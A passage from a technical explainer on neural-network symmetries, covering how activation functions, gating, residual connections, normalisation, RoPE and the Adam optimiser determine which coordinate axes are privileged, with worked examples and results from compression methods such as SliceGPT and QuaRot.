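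The same identity, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, gives an example in which the incoming weights of ReLU neurons can be rotated by any angle. A linear readout can use it to recover z from two neurons with opposite incoming weights. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four ReLU neurons whose incoming weights point in directions 90 degrees apart in a plane. These neurons form two opposite pairs, so a linear readout can recover a two-dimensional input exactly. If we rotate all four weight vectors by the same angle and adjust the readout, it still recovers the input exactly.

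Turning the neurons in this way does not rotate the activation vectors. A rotation would preserve the dot product of two activation vectors (multiply entry by entry and add), but for two inputs of length 1 at right angles to each other, it varies between 0 and ½ as the neurons turn. The network as a whole still only copies its input, which is a linear function, so its axes can be chosen as freely as those of a linear network. An activation function singles out axes in the function a network computes only if the rest of the network uses the nonlinearity.

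### Gated layers and the sign of a neuron

Many recent language models use gated layers, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, write such a layer as

W_out(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In SwiGLU, a common version, σ is SiLU. Each neuron has a gate vector g, a second input vector u and an output vector v, and it adds SiLU(g·x)(u·x)v to the layer's output.

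No activation function acts on u·x, so we can multiply u by any nonzero number c and divide v by c without changing the output. If c is −1, the neuron's activation changes sign on every input. For example, if g·x is 2 and u·x is 3, the activation is about 5.28 in the original network and −5.28 in the rewritten one. The neuron still adds the same vector because v also changes sign.

The sign of a SwiGLU neuron's activation therefore has no meaning without the sign of its output vector. Suppose a neuron has its largest positive activations on French text and its largest negative ones on computer code. In an equivalent network with both signs flipped, French text would produce the largest negative activations and code the largest positive ones. A researcher who collected only the highest activations would call it a French neuron in the first network and a code neuron in the second, so interpreting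 the neuron requires looking at both extremes.

The gate vector has no such freedom, because SiLU's group contains only reorderings. Reversing g with the identity SiLU(z) = z + SiLU(−z) leaves an extra term, (g·x)(u·x)v, which is quadratic in the input, so neurons that act linearly cannot absorb it. On the input side of a neuron, Avrahamy and colleagues analyse gate vectors rather than u because the gate's activation is mostly positive, which simplifies the analysis.

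A bilinear layer keeps the multiplication but drops σ, so its activations are (W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x). Even without an activation function, the multiplication singles out the neuron axes. To see this, write p and q for the two vectors before multiplication, and suppose that invertible matrices A, C and B satisfy

(Ap) ⊙ (Cq) = B(p ⊙ q) for every p and q.

The i-th entry on the left contains the terms aᵢⱼcᵢₖpⱼqₖ, while the right side contains only products with matching positions, such as p₁q₁. Every aᵢⱼcᵢₖ with j ≠ k must therefore be zero. Since no row of A or C can be all zeros, each row has exactly one nonzero entry, in the same position in both matrices. The changes that pass through therefore reorder and scale the neurons without mixing them.

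A bilinear neuron computes the same function if you swap its two input vectors, g and u, or multiply each by any nonzero factor and rescale the output vector to compensate. Some bilinear networks have more freedom. If g equals u within each neuron, the neuron squares g·x, and when a single output adds up these squares with equal weights, any rotation that mixes the neurons leaves the output unchanged.

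### Redundant neurons

The networks considered so far kept the same number of neurons. Theiss and colleagues also let the number change, and they sort the resulting symmetries of networks with one hidden layer into several kinds of group.

- A duplicate group replaces one neuron with several copies that have the same incoming weights and bias. Their outgoing weights add up to those of the original.
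- A zero group consists of neurons with the same incoming weights and bias whose outgoing weights add up to zero. It has no effect on the output. A single neuron with zero outgoing weights also counts.
- A linear group contains neurons that read a direction and neurons that read its opposite, with outgoing weights that add up to zero. With ReLU, GELU or SiLU, the nonlinear parts cancel and leave a linear function. Several such groups can cancel one another, as in the tent example.

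Functions such as sigmoid have related symmetry groups, in which reversing a neuron leaves a constant instead of a linear term. Theiss and colleagues prove that all these symmetries change the hidden activations through only three operations and their inverses: adding, duplicating and scaling a feature. A feature here is the list of one neuron's activations across all inputs.

None of the three operations mixes existing neurons. In a ReLU network, each neuron has a boundary, the set of inputs at which it switches on or off. Theiss and colleagues call a boundary essential if the neurons that share it together create a crease in the network's function there. Every version of the network that these symmetries can produce has at least one neuron with that boundary, although it may be active on the other side. In a minimal tanh network, the individual features also persist, up to scale and sign.

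The catalogue is not complete for every activation function, and Theiss and colleagues do not claim that it is. For example, rotating squared neurons replaces all the original features with mixtures, which no combination of adding, duplicating and scaling can do.

#### How redundancy distorts comparisons

Redundant neurons can greatly change which inputs a network appears to treat as similar. Theiss and colleagues demonstrate this with the XOR networks described earlier. Of their 1,000 training runs, 296 reached a loss close to zero, and these produced the six types of solution. With inputs of −1 or 1, three types depend only on the difference x₂ − x₁, and the other three depend only on the sum x₁ + x₂. Both families answer correctly on the four training inputs but compute different functions elsewhere.

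One network in the first family has the neurons ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), for which the correct answer is yes, produce activations of (0, 2) and (2, 0). The dot product of these activations is zero, so the network appears to represent the inputs as unrelated. Adding a third neuron, 10 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2), with an outgoing weight of zero changes the activations to (0, 2, 20) and (2, 0, 20). These point in almost the same direction, but the network's output is unchanged for every input.

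Theiss and colleagues separate these effects by splitting the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs into contributions from single neurons. Neurons with essential boundaries make up the essential part of the table, and the rest make up the auxiliary part. They took a neuron from one family, added it to a network from another, duplicated it and rescaled both copies. The essential part was still almost uncorrelated with the table of the family that supplied the neuron, but the auxiliary part matched that table almost perfectly and dominated the total.

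Adding neurons widens the range of possible distortions, up to limits that do not depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, these limits typically allow a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference table. With 100 images, 4,949 neurons beyond the minimum are enough. This shows that such networks exist, without showing that training finds them, but a high similarity score alone is still poor evidence that two wide networks compute the same function. In the XOR example, studying one neuron at a time would be more informative, since the two original neurons are still there and the added one has no outgoing weight.

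### What weight decay selects

Weight decay penalises the sum of a network's squared weights, so we can work out which scale of a ReLU neuron it favours.

Let s be the length of a neuron's incoming weight vector, including its bias, and let t be the length of its outgoing weight vector. Multiplying the incoming vector by c and dividing the outgoing vector by c changes their contribution to the penalty from s² + t² to c²s² + t²/c². The product of the lengths stays st, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. The left-pixel neuron in the original ReLU example has an incoming weight of 5 and outgoing weights of 1 and 2, so s is 5, t is about 2.24 and the sum of squares is 30. Setting c to about 0.67 makes both lengths about 3.34 and reduces the sum to about 22.4.

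Rescaling does not affect the training loss, so if a neuron's two lengths differed, balancing them would lower the loss plus the penalty. Every ReLU neuron is therefore balanced at any minimum of that sum, provided the penalty applies equally to all these weights and biases. If training stops before reaching a minimum, the neurons may be unbalanced.

Weight decay leaves several other symmetries intact. Reversing the sign of a SwiGLU neuron does not change any squared weight. In the network of squared neurons, W and OW have the same sum of squares, so the penalty is the same for every rotation. The two versions of the tent network also have equal penalties. In these examples, weight decay can fix a neuron's scale, but not the direction of its input weights or the side on which it is active.

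Redundant neurons matter less in the networks Theiss and colleagues consider, which have the smallest sum of squared weights among those that their symmetries connect. Under certain conditions, the auxiliary part of the dot-product table disappears, because auxiliary neurons add to that sum without helping to compute the function. Duplicates can remain, but balanced copies together contribute as much to the table as a single balanced neuron. Each essential boundary then counts in proportion to its contribution to the function.

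Reversing a neuron leaves behind a linear term, and the resulting table is unique if no combination of these terms adds up to zero. All six types of XOR solution meet this condition, so for each type, the smallest-norm networks have the same table at every width of two or more neurons. The tent network does not meet it, because its terms x + 1, −2x and x − 1 add up to zero.

### Recovering the neurons from the function

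If reordering and rescaling neurons are the only ways to rewrite a network without changing its function, the function determines which direction each neuron reads. Researchers call such a network identifiable.

Sussmann showed in 1992 that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function and neither has redundant neurons, they differ only in the order and signs of their neurons. A neuron is redundant if it has no effect on the output, if its activation is constant, or if it has the same incoming weights and bias as another neuron, up to sign. If one of these networks has no redundant neurons, the function it computes determines its neuron axes.

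*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extends this to deep tanh networks, where the function also determines the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. The proof assumes that all weights and biases are nonzero, that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value, and that the ratios between certain weights are not simple fractions. Randomly drawn weights would almost certainly satisfy these conditions.

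A ReLU network's neurons are visible in the shape of its function. A first-layer neuron that computes ReLU(L − 2) switches on at L = 2, and the function usually has a crease along that boundary. The neuron's incoming weights point at right angles to the crease. The boundaries of neurons in later layers bend where they cross those of earlier neurons, and the bends give information about the weights between the two. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2020) presents an algorithm that locates these boundaries using only the network's outputs. It recovered the weights of both trained and untrained networks, up to reordering and rescaling. The method needs enough of the boundaries to cross visibly, so it does not work for every network.

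Other results show that identifiable networks exist for certain architectures. Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, construct one for any eligible architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output. No other symmetry can therefore work for all weights in these architectures, though particular weights may still have one. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks*, study architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. They find whole regions of weight space where networks have no further symmetries, so identifiability is not limited to a few carefully chosen weights.

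Grillo and Montúfar prove that such regions exist for every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. They also show that the number of independent ways the function can vary is at most the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, and that every such architecture reaches this maximum. The hidden neurons are subtracted because each can be rescaled by a positive number without changing the function. A layer of 100 neurons therefore has 100 continuous degrees of freedom that leave the function unchanged, whereas the rotations of a 100-dimensional space have 4,950. In these regions, a ReLU network's neurons cannot be continuously rotated without changing the function.

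Still, not every ReLU network is identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar also find regions of weight space where no neuron can be removed, yet the weights can change continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function. In tanh networks with one hidden layer, by contrast, redundant neurons are the only obstacle to identifiability.

One reason a network can be rewritten with different neurons is that later layers can hide an earlier neuron's threshold. Suppose a first-layer neuron computes h = ReLU(x) and the only neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(h − 1). The second neuron is inactive until x reaches 1, so the output has no kink at x = 0, where the first neuron switches on. Replacing the first neuron with ReLU(x + 0.5) and the second with ReLU(h − 1.5) still gives ReLU(x − 1). Gegenfurtner and colleagues analyse hidden activation boundaries like this one in networks with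 two hidden layers. They also construct networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable by itself but the whole network is not.

*Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives geometric conditions that rule out such cases. If two ReLU networks of the same shape satisfy these conditions and compute the same function on a suitable region of inputs, their weights differ at most by reordering and rescaling. Agreement on a finite dataset is a much weaker requirement, and the two families of XOR networks meet it.

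## What do residual connections do to the basis?

In a plain feed-forward network, each hidden layer can have its own change of coordinates, because the next weight matrix can undo it. A residual connection, or skip connection, carries a layer's activations past the next few layers and adds them to their output. No weight matrix acts on the activations it carries, so any change of coordinates remains when they are added. Transformers and ResNets (a family of image classifiers) both rely on residual connections.

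### One order and one scale for joined layers

A ResNet block receives a vector s, computes an update and applies ReLU to the sum. With one hidden layer inside the block, it computes

h = ReLU(W₁s + b₁)

s′ = ReLU(s + W₂h + b₂).

Suppose the earlier layers now produce As instead of s, where A belongs to ReLU's group and so only reorders coordinates and multiplies them by positive numbers. Replacing W₁ with W₁A⁻¹ cancels the change inside the block, so h stays the same. But the addition still receives As from the skip connection. If we also multiply W₂ and b₂ by some matrix A′, the sum becomes

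As + A′(W₂h + b₂).

For later layers to compensate, this sum must equal B(s + W₂h + b₂) for a single matrix B and every input. Unless the update depends linearly on s, that requires A, A′ and B to be the same matrix. The sum is then A(s + W₂h + b₂), and because A commutes with the ReLU, the block outputs As′. The same argument applies to the next block, so all layers joined by skip connections must share one A.

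For example, let s be (5, 2) and the update be (1, 3), so their sum is (6, 5). Swapping the coordinates of both gives (2, 5) + (3, 1) = (5, 6), which is the original sum with its coordinates swapped. Swapping only the coordinates of s gives (2, 5) + (1, 3) = (3, 8), which mixes the two channels.

Godfrey and colleagues derive the shared matrix for blocks whose last ReLU comes just before the addition instead of after it. In both designs, the addition forces the layers to share a matrix, and the ReLU limits that matrix to reordering and positive scaling. The layers can stop sharing a matrix where a skip connection has its own weight matrix, as in many ResNets where the width changes, because those weights can convert one order into another.

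Layers joined by residual connections share one scale per channel, so ten joined layers of 100 channels have 100 free scales instead of 1,000. They also share a channel order, so channel 7 after one block corresponds to channel 7 after the next in every equivalent version of the network. In a plain network, each layer's channels can be renumbered independently.

The hidden neurons h inside a block feed only W₂, so we can transform them with a matrix C from ReLU's group, chosen separately from the stream's matrix A. This replaces W₁ with CW₁A⁻¹, b₁ with Cb₁ and W₂ with AW₂C⁻¹. The hidden axes are as privileged as those of any ReLU layer, but their order and scale are independent of the stream's.

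This complicates stitching, which compares two networks by connecting the early layers of one to the later layers of the other through a matrix. If two networks compute the same function and differ only by A and C, we can cut them between blocks and insert A, and the stitched network will work perfectly. If we cut them inside a block, inserting C gives the right hidden activations, but the skip connection still carries s where the second network uses the product As. A matrix applied to h can't correct this, so stitching inside a block can fail even when the networks are equivalent, as Godfrey and colleagues point out.

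### Removing the ReLU after the addition

Without the final ReLU, the block computes s′ = s + W₂h + b₂. The vector passed between blocks is now a running sum, and no function acts on its coordinates one at a time. The blocks must still share a change-of-basis matrix A, but A no longer has to commute with an activation function, so it can be any invertible matrix. To change the basis, we replace W₁ with W₁A⁻¹ and multiply W₂ and b₂ on the left by A.

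The 53-degree rotation used earlier turns (5, 2) into (1.4, 5.2) and the update (1, 3) into (−1.8, 2.6). These add up to (−0.4, 7.8), which is the rotated version of (6, 5), so the next block can undo the rotation. A ReLU after the addition would change the result to (0, 7.8), and the next block could no longer recover (6, 5).

Godfrey and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 without the ReLU after the residual addition. It classified 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a network can do well without this ReLU. They used this network and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, to test whether removing the ReLU makes single channels less interpretable.

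ConvNeXt also has no activation function after the addition, but it is a less clean example because each of its blocks starts with a depthwise convolution, which applies a separate small filter to each channel. If one channel's filter detects edges and another's blurs the image, no single filter applied to a mixture of the two channels can do both. So the architecture still treats individual channels differently from mixtures of them. The modified ResNet-50 has no depthwise step, and its convolutions combine all the channels. Its batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, but after training the scaling factors are fixed, so the neighbouring weights can absorb them.

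### Rotating a transformer's residual stream

A transformer's residual stream is a running sum of the same kind. Leaving out normalisation for the moment, an MLP block computes

x′ = x + W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

where x is the stream vector for one token. An attention block reads the stream through its query, key and value matrices and adds its result through an output matrix. To rotate the stream by a matrix R, we change the weights as follows.

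| Weights | What they do | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Token and position embeddings | Set the initial stream vector | Multiply by R on the left |
| W_in, and the query, key and value matrices | Read from the stream | Multiply by R⁻¹ on the right |
| W_out and the attention output matrix, with their biases | Add to the stream | Multiply by R on the left |
| Unembedding, which produces the scores for the next token | Reads from the stream | Multiply by R⁻¹ on the right |

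The new MLP block receives Rx and computes

Rx + RW_out σ(W_in R⁻¹Rx + b_in) + Rb_out = Rx′.

The same cancellation happens in every block, and the unembedding removes the rotation at the end, so the model's outputs don't change. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves this for transformers with RMSNorm normalisation (discussed below) and calls it computational invariance. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies the same rules to vision transformers, whose embeddings represent image patches.

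Because R⁻¹R cancels inside the activation function, every MLP neuron has exactly the same activation as before, and only the entries of its weight vectors change. The stream coordinates a neuron adds to most will therefore differ between equivalent models, but the dot product of its output vector with a word's unembedding vector will stay the same, since R acts on one vector and R⁻¹ on the other.

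### How normalisation limits the changes

Transformers usually normalise a copy of the stream before passing it to each block. RMSNorm, common in recent language models, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is its length up to a constant factor. Rotating the vector before RMSNorm therefore gives the same result as rotating it afterwards, as with the radial activation functions described earlier.

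Stretching a coordinate does not work the same way. Doubling the first coordinate increases the length of (3, 4) from 5 to about 7.2 but leaves the length of (0, 4) at 4. The next matrix would have to correct by a different factor for each input, which a fixed matrix cannot do. It can correct only for changes that multiply every length by the same number, which are rotations combined with one overall scale.

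The model's weights can compensate for any full-rank linear transformation of the stream, as Elhage and colleagues say, but only if there is no normalisation. *DOTResize* (2025), a method for making language models narrower, handles RMSNorm by splitting a general invertible matrix into a rotation and a triangular matrix. Only the rotation passes through RMSNorm, and other weights absorb the triangular matrix.

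#### Gains

RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain. This looks like an operation that privileges the axes, since a rotation does not generally pass through it. However, the next step is always a matrix multiplication, and

W_in(Gn) = (W_in G)n,

where n is the normalised vector and G is a diagonal matrix of gains. We can therefore multiply each column of W_in by its gain and set all the gains to 1. With gains of 2 and 1, for example, a neuron with incoming weights (1, 3) gets the weights (2, 3) and computes the same thing. After this, the rotation passes through as before. The same folding is needed for every matrix that reads the normalised vector.

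A block's weight matrices can absorb the normalisation gains when those gains act only on the copy of the stream that the block reads. In the original transformer, normalisation came after the addition, so the gains also multiplied the vector carried by the next skip connection. That path has no weight matrix to absorb them, so unequal gains make the architecture privilege the stream's coordinates to some extent. The same is true of models that apply gains to a block's output just before adding it to the stream.

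#### Mean subtraction

LayerNorm, an older alternative, subtracts the average of the coordinates from each of them before rescaling. This removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), which *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as the reason LayerNorm does not allow every rotation. LayerNorm still allows rotations that leave this direction fixed. The all-ones direction makes the same angle with every axis, so the subtraction singles out one direction without favouring any coordinate.

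Ashkboos and colleagues remove even this exception by subtracting the average earlier. They apply the subtraction to the embeddings and to every matrix and bias that adds to the stream, so the stream's average is always zero. This doesn't change the model's output, because every block would have discarded the average anyway. LayerNorm is then equivalent to RMSNorm followed by gains and a bias, both of which the next layer can absorb. The converted model allows any rotation of the stream.

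*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the argument to streams of different widths. A matrix with more rows than columns can map the stream into a larger space without changing any lengths or angles, and the next matrix can map it back. The function the network computes therefore determines neither the number of coordinates in the stream nor their basis.

Elhage and colleagues tested the symmetry on a trained 200-million-parameter language model. They used a version of RMSNorm with a single gain for all coordinates, then multiplied the model's matrices by a random rotation or its inverse. The loss rose slightly on average, but by far less than it varied between training runs with different random seeds. Rounding errors therefore do not make the model depend on its original axes.

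### Compressing models by rotating them

Several methods for compressing language models depend on this symmetry. They choose a rotation that makes a model easier to compress, build the rotation into the weights, and then remove information. Any loss of accuracy comes from removing information.

SliceGPT makes the residual stream narrower. It runs sample text through the model, finds the directions in which the activations are largest on average, and rotates the stream so that its coordinates follow them. It then deletes the coordinates with the smallest average activations, along with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. Ashkboos and colleagues found that different blocks needed different rotations. They had to add a matrix to each skip connection to convert between the two rotations, because the connection would otherwise carry the old coordinates into the next block. This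 adds some computation, but the narrower matrices save more.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On LLaMA-2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter language model, slicing away 25% raised perplexity from 3.32 to 4.60. The model kept 96% of its average accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks, or 99% after further training. When they deleted the rows or columns with the smallest norms without rotating, perplexity rose into the thousands after a few deletions. The original coordinates were evidently a poor guide to which parts could be removed.

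#### Rotation and rounding

Rotation also helps with quantisation, which saves memory by rounding numbers to a few allowed values. The largest coordinate of a vector usually determines the spacing of these values, so a single very large coordinate, which trained transformers often have, makes the rounding coarse for all the others.

Suppose we round (70, 1, −2, 3) to multiples of one seventh of its largest entry, a common scheme for 4-bit numbers. The spacing is 10, which gives (70, 0, 0, 0). If we first rotate the vector to (36, 32, 35, 37), the spacing falls to about 5.3. Rounding and rotating back then gives roughly (71.4, 2.6, −2.6, 2.6), which preserves some of the small entries and reduces the total squared error from 14 to about 5.

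*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applied this to the LLaMA-2 models, storing all weights, activations and cached attention values in 4 bits. The perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 5.47 to 6.10, while two earlier 4-bit methods without rotation raised it to 14.26 and 83.12. The 70-billion-parameter model kept 99% of its accuracy on reasoning tasks.

QuaRot also shows that this symmetry does not extend to the MLP activations. Its rotation of the residual stream can be merged into the weights, so it adds no time when the model runs. QuaRot rotates the MLP activations too, but that rotation cannot be merged into the weights before the activation function. The model has to compute it each time, just before W_out, whose weights contain the inverse. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) found that a similar rotation made an MLP block of LLaMA-2 7B's size take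 3.2% to 5.1% longer.

Rotations that are equivalent at full precision can give very different results after rounding. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B before quantising it to 4 bits, and the best gave an average accuracy 13 points above the worst. Learning the rotation while leaving the other weights fixed gave 64.0%, compared with 66.9% for the unquantised model. The axes matter because rounding is a nonlinear operation on each coordinate. A heavily quantised model therefore has privileged axes in its residual stream even if the original model did not.

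Newer methods use the same freedom for other purposes. *La RoSA* (2025) rotates activations layer by layer to make them sparse, and *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) looks for rotations that make the weights easier to approximate with structured matrices. Bento and Seabra learn rotations while the model is still training. In their tests, the learned rotations did not change perplexity at full precision. With 4-bit weights, the rotations lowered perplexity from 13.22 to 5.45 on LLaMA-2 7B but did not improve accuracy on reasoning tasks.

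### Coordinates inside an attention head

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. The dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much the first attends to the second. The head then takes a weighted average of the values, multiplies it by its output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream.

Attention averages values linearly, so any invertible change to a head's values passes through the averaging. We can multiply the head's value matrix by an invertible matrix M and its part of the output matrix by M⁻¹ without changing the output. M need not be a rotation, because there is no normalisation between the two matrices. Each head has its own attention weights, so M cannot mix values from different heads, though whole heads can be reordered.

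Queries and keys have the same freedom in a basic transformer. If we multiply the keys by M and the queries by the transpose of M⁻¹, every dot product stays the same. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) restricts this freedom. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. The attention score then depends on the distance between the tokens.

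Suppose we double the first coordinate of a pair in every key and halve it in every query. When the relative rotation is zero, the score multiplies first coordinates together and the changes cancel. When it is 90 degrees, the score multiplies the first coordinate of each vector by the second of the other, so one product doubles, the other halves, and the score generally changes. The score stays the same if we scale both coordinates of a pair equally in the keys and inversely in the queries, or if we rotate the pair by the same angle in both, since rotations in a plane can be applied in any order. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that, apart from exceptional weights, the only symmetries of attention with RoPE are these changes to queries and keys, invertible changes to values, and reordering of heads. Older encodings that add a position vector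 to the input still allow any invertible change to the keys, as long as the queries change to compensate.

For a head with 128 coordinates, RoPE reduces the number of free parameters in M from 16,384 to 128. Many models also make several query heads share the same keys, and those heads must then share one M. According to the formula in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), a layer with 32 such heads and eight sets of keys has 1,024 of these free parameters, compared with 524,288 in a basic transformer. Because of the same restriction, QuaRot has to rotate queries and keys while the model runs, after RoPE is applied, whereas it builds its rotation of the values into the weights.

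RoPE therefore ties each pair of coordinates to its own rotation speed but leaves the axes within the pair arbitrary. It also does not fix the lengths of keys or the angles between them, because each pair can have a different scale. This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that KeyDiff can discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. The paper instead proposes measuring how much the attention scores would change on average if one key replaced another, which gives the same result in both models.

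Yao and colleagues acknowledge that training produces one particular set of weights, so the angles between a model's keys are facts about that model. But they argue that a researcher needs evidence from several training runs before attributing such facts to anything more general. The same applies to the coordinates of the residual stream.

The table below lists the changes that preserve a standard transformer's function at full precision, assuming that the model normalises only the copies of the residual stream that its blocks read and that the normalisation gains have been multiplied into the matrices that follow.

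| Place | Allowed changes of coordinates | Do single coordinates have architectural standing? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | One rotation and one overall scale, shared by all blocks; with LayerNorm, the rotation must also keep the all-ones direction in place | No |
| MLP activations | Reordering neurons; also positive scaling with ReLU, or scaling by any nonzero number with SwiGLU | Yes |
| MLP outputs | The same rotation and scale as the residual stream | No |
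| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible matrix for a head's keys, with the compensating matrix for its queries | No |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | A rotation and a scale for each pair of coordinates | No, but each pair does |
| Values | Any invertible matrix within a head | No |

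## Why do trained transformers favour some residual-stream coordinates?

A few residual-stream coordinates stand out in trained language models, which is unexpected because a standard transformer computes the same function after any rotation of its residual stream. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found coordinates whose values were up to 20 times larger than those of the others. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a single 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 values of magnitude 6 or more across the layers, all in the same six coordinates. Setting such coordinates to zero raised the model's perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while zeroing the same number of random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

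A very strong feature would not explain this. In a stream with 1,280 dimensions, a feature of length 100 that points in a random direction has a typical coordinate of 100/√1280, or about 2.8. A single coordinate can hold most of the length only if the direction lies close to an axis. This is extremely unlikely by chance, so something in the model or its training must favour the axes.

### The kurtosis test

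Counting values above 6 depends on an arbitrary threshold. In their 2023 study of the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues therefore also used kurtosis, which measures how much of a set of numbers' variation comes from extreme values. For the coordinates xᵢ of one token's activation vector, with average μ, it is

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)².

If the axes are arbitrary, each feature should point in a random direction, and its coordinates should look like a sample from a Gaussian distribution. One can draw a random direction by taking an independent Gaussian number for each coordinate and dividing the vector by its length. This favours no direction, because the probability of a set of independent Gaussian numbers depends only on the sum of their squares, which is the vector's squared length. With thousands of dimensions, the length barely varies between draws,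 so dividing by it only changes the scale of the Gaussian numbers.

An activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Each coordinate is then a weighted sum of independent Gaussian numbers, which is itself Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian number z, the average of z² is 1, and integration by parts shows that the average of z⁴ is three times that, so the kurtosis is 3. Rescaling z doesn't change the kurtosis, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

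If 1,279 coordinates are drawn from a standard Gaussian and the remaining one is 50, their kurtosis is about 560. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates, giving them a typical size of 1.7 and a kurtosis close to 3.

A kurtosis far above 3 is therefore evidence that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that they are arbitrary. The kurtosis would also be 3 if every coordinate represented a separate concept and the strengths of these concepts followed a Gaussian distribution. Elhage and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they expect most concepts to be absent from most inputs. Some researchers report excess kurtosis, which is the kurtosis minus 3, so its value for a Gaussian is zero.

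### Ruling out the architecture

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates exceeded 6 at least once in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. The activations' kurtosis was far above 3 but fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values were specific to the model's own axes.

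"Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream" first considers LayerNorm, whose mean subtraction and separate gain for each coordinate depend on the axes. It describes a model trained instead with a single-gain RMSNorm, which does not depend on the axes. This model performed as well as the original, and its extreme values were, if anything, slightly larger, so LayerNorm's axis dependence was not needed to produce them.

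Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited precision and lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. The earlier test, which rotated the finished model, shows that rounding doesn't make a running model depend on its original axes, but rounding could still affect the gradients during training.

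To test this, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. In one, every block used the same rotation, so all the blocks shared a set of axes that differed from the stream's. In the other, each read from and write to the stream had its own rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original model.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis just before the MLP weights |
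|---|---|---|
| No added rotation | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Similar to the original model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

The models trained equally well when information had to pass between unrelated sets of axes, which is hard to explain if aligned axes were important for precision. In the model with a shared rotation, the extreme values appeared along the axes in which the blocks stored their weights, not along the stream's axes. With independent rotations, each block's axes pointed in random directions relative to the other blocks' axes, and only small effects remained. Large outliers therefore seem to require many blocks to build up the same coordinates.

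This suggested that the cause was Adam, an optimiser (training algorithm) that adjusts each stored weight separately. But Elhage and colleagues reached that conclusion by elimination, without training a model with a different optimiser, so they held it only provisionally and left open the possibility of another mechanism.

### Why Adam depends on the axes

Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It adds a small constant ε to the square root of the second and divides the first by the result. On the first step, after Adam corrects for starting the averages at zero, this is almost exactly the gradient divided by its absolute value, so every weight moves by almost exactly the learning rate.

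For example, suppose two weights have a gradient of (3, 4) and the learning rate is 1. We can also take the optimiser's step in coordinates rotated by the 53-degree matrix used earlier, then rotate the result back.

| | Step along the original axes | Step along the rotated axes | The rotated step, turned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−3, −4) | (1.4, −4.8) | (−3, −4) |
| Adam | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−0.2, −1.4) |

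Rotating the coordinates does not change the step that gradient descent takes, but it does change Adam's. Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring then rotating does not give the same result as rotating then squaring. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that reordering the weights or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam. These are also the changes that can be made before or after tanh with the same result.

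Singh also demonstrated the effect in transformers. Rotating each attention head's queries and keys together changes a model's weights but not its outputs, so two copies can start with different weights and identical outputs. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent, apart from tiny numerical differences, but diverged on the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

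In a matrix that writes to the residual stream, each row holds the weights for one stream coordinate. Adam treats each of these weights separately, so its updates distinguish the stream's axes from mixtures of them, even though the function the model computes does not. This explains how Adam can favour the axes, but not why it makes a few coordinates so large.

### Training with a different optimiser

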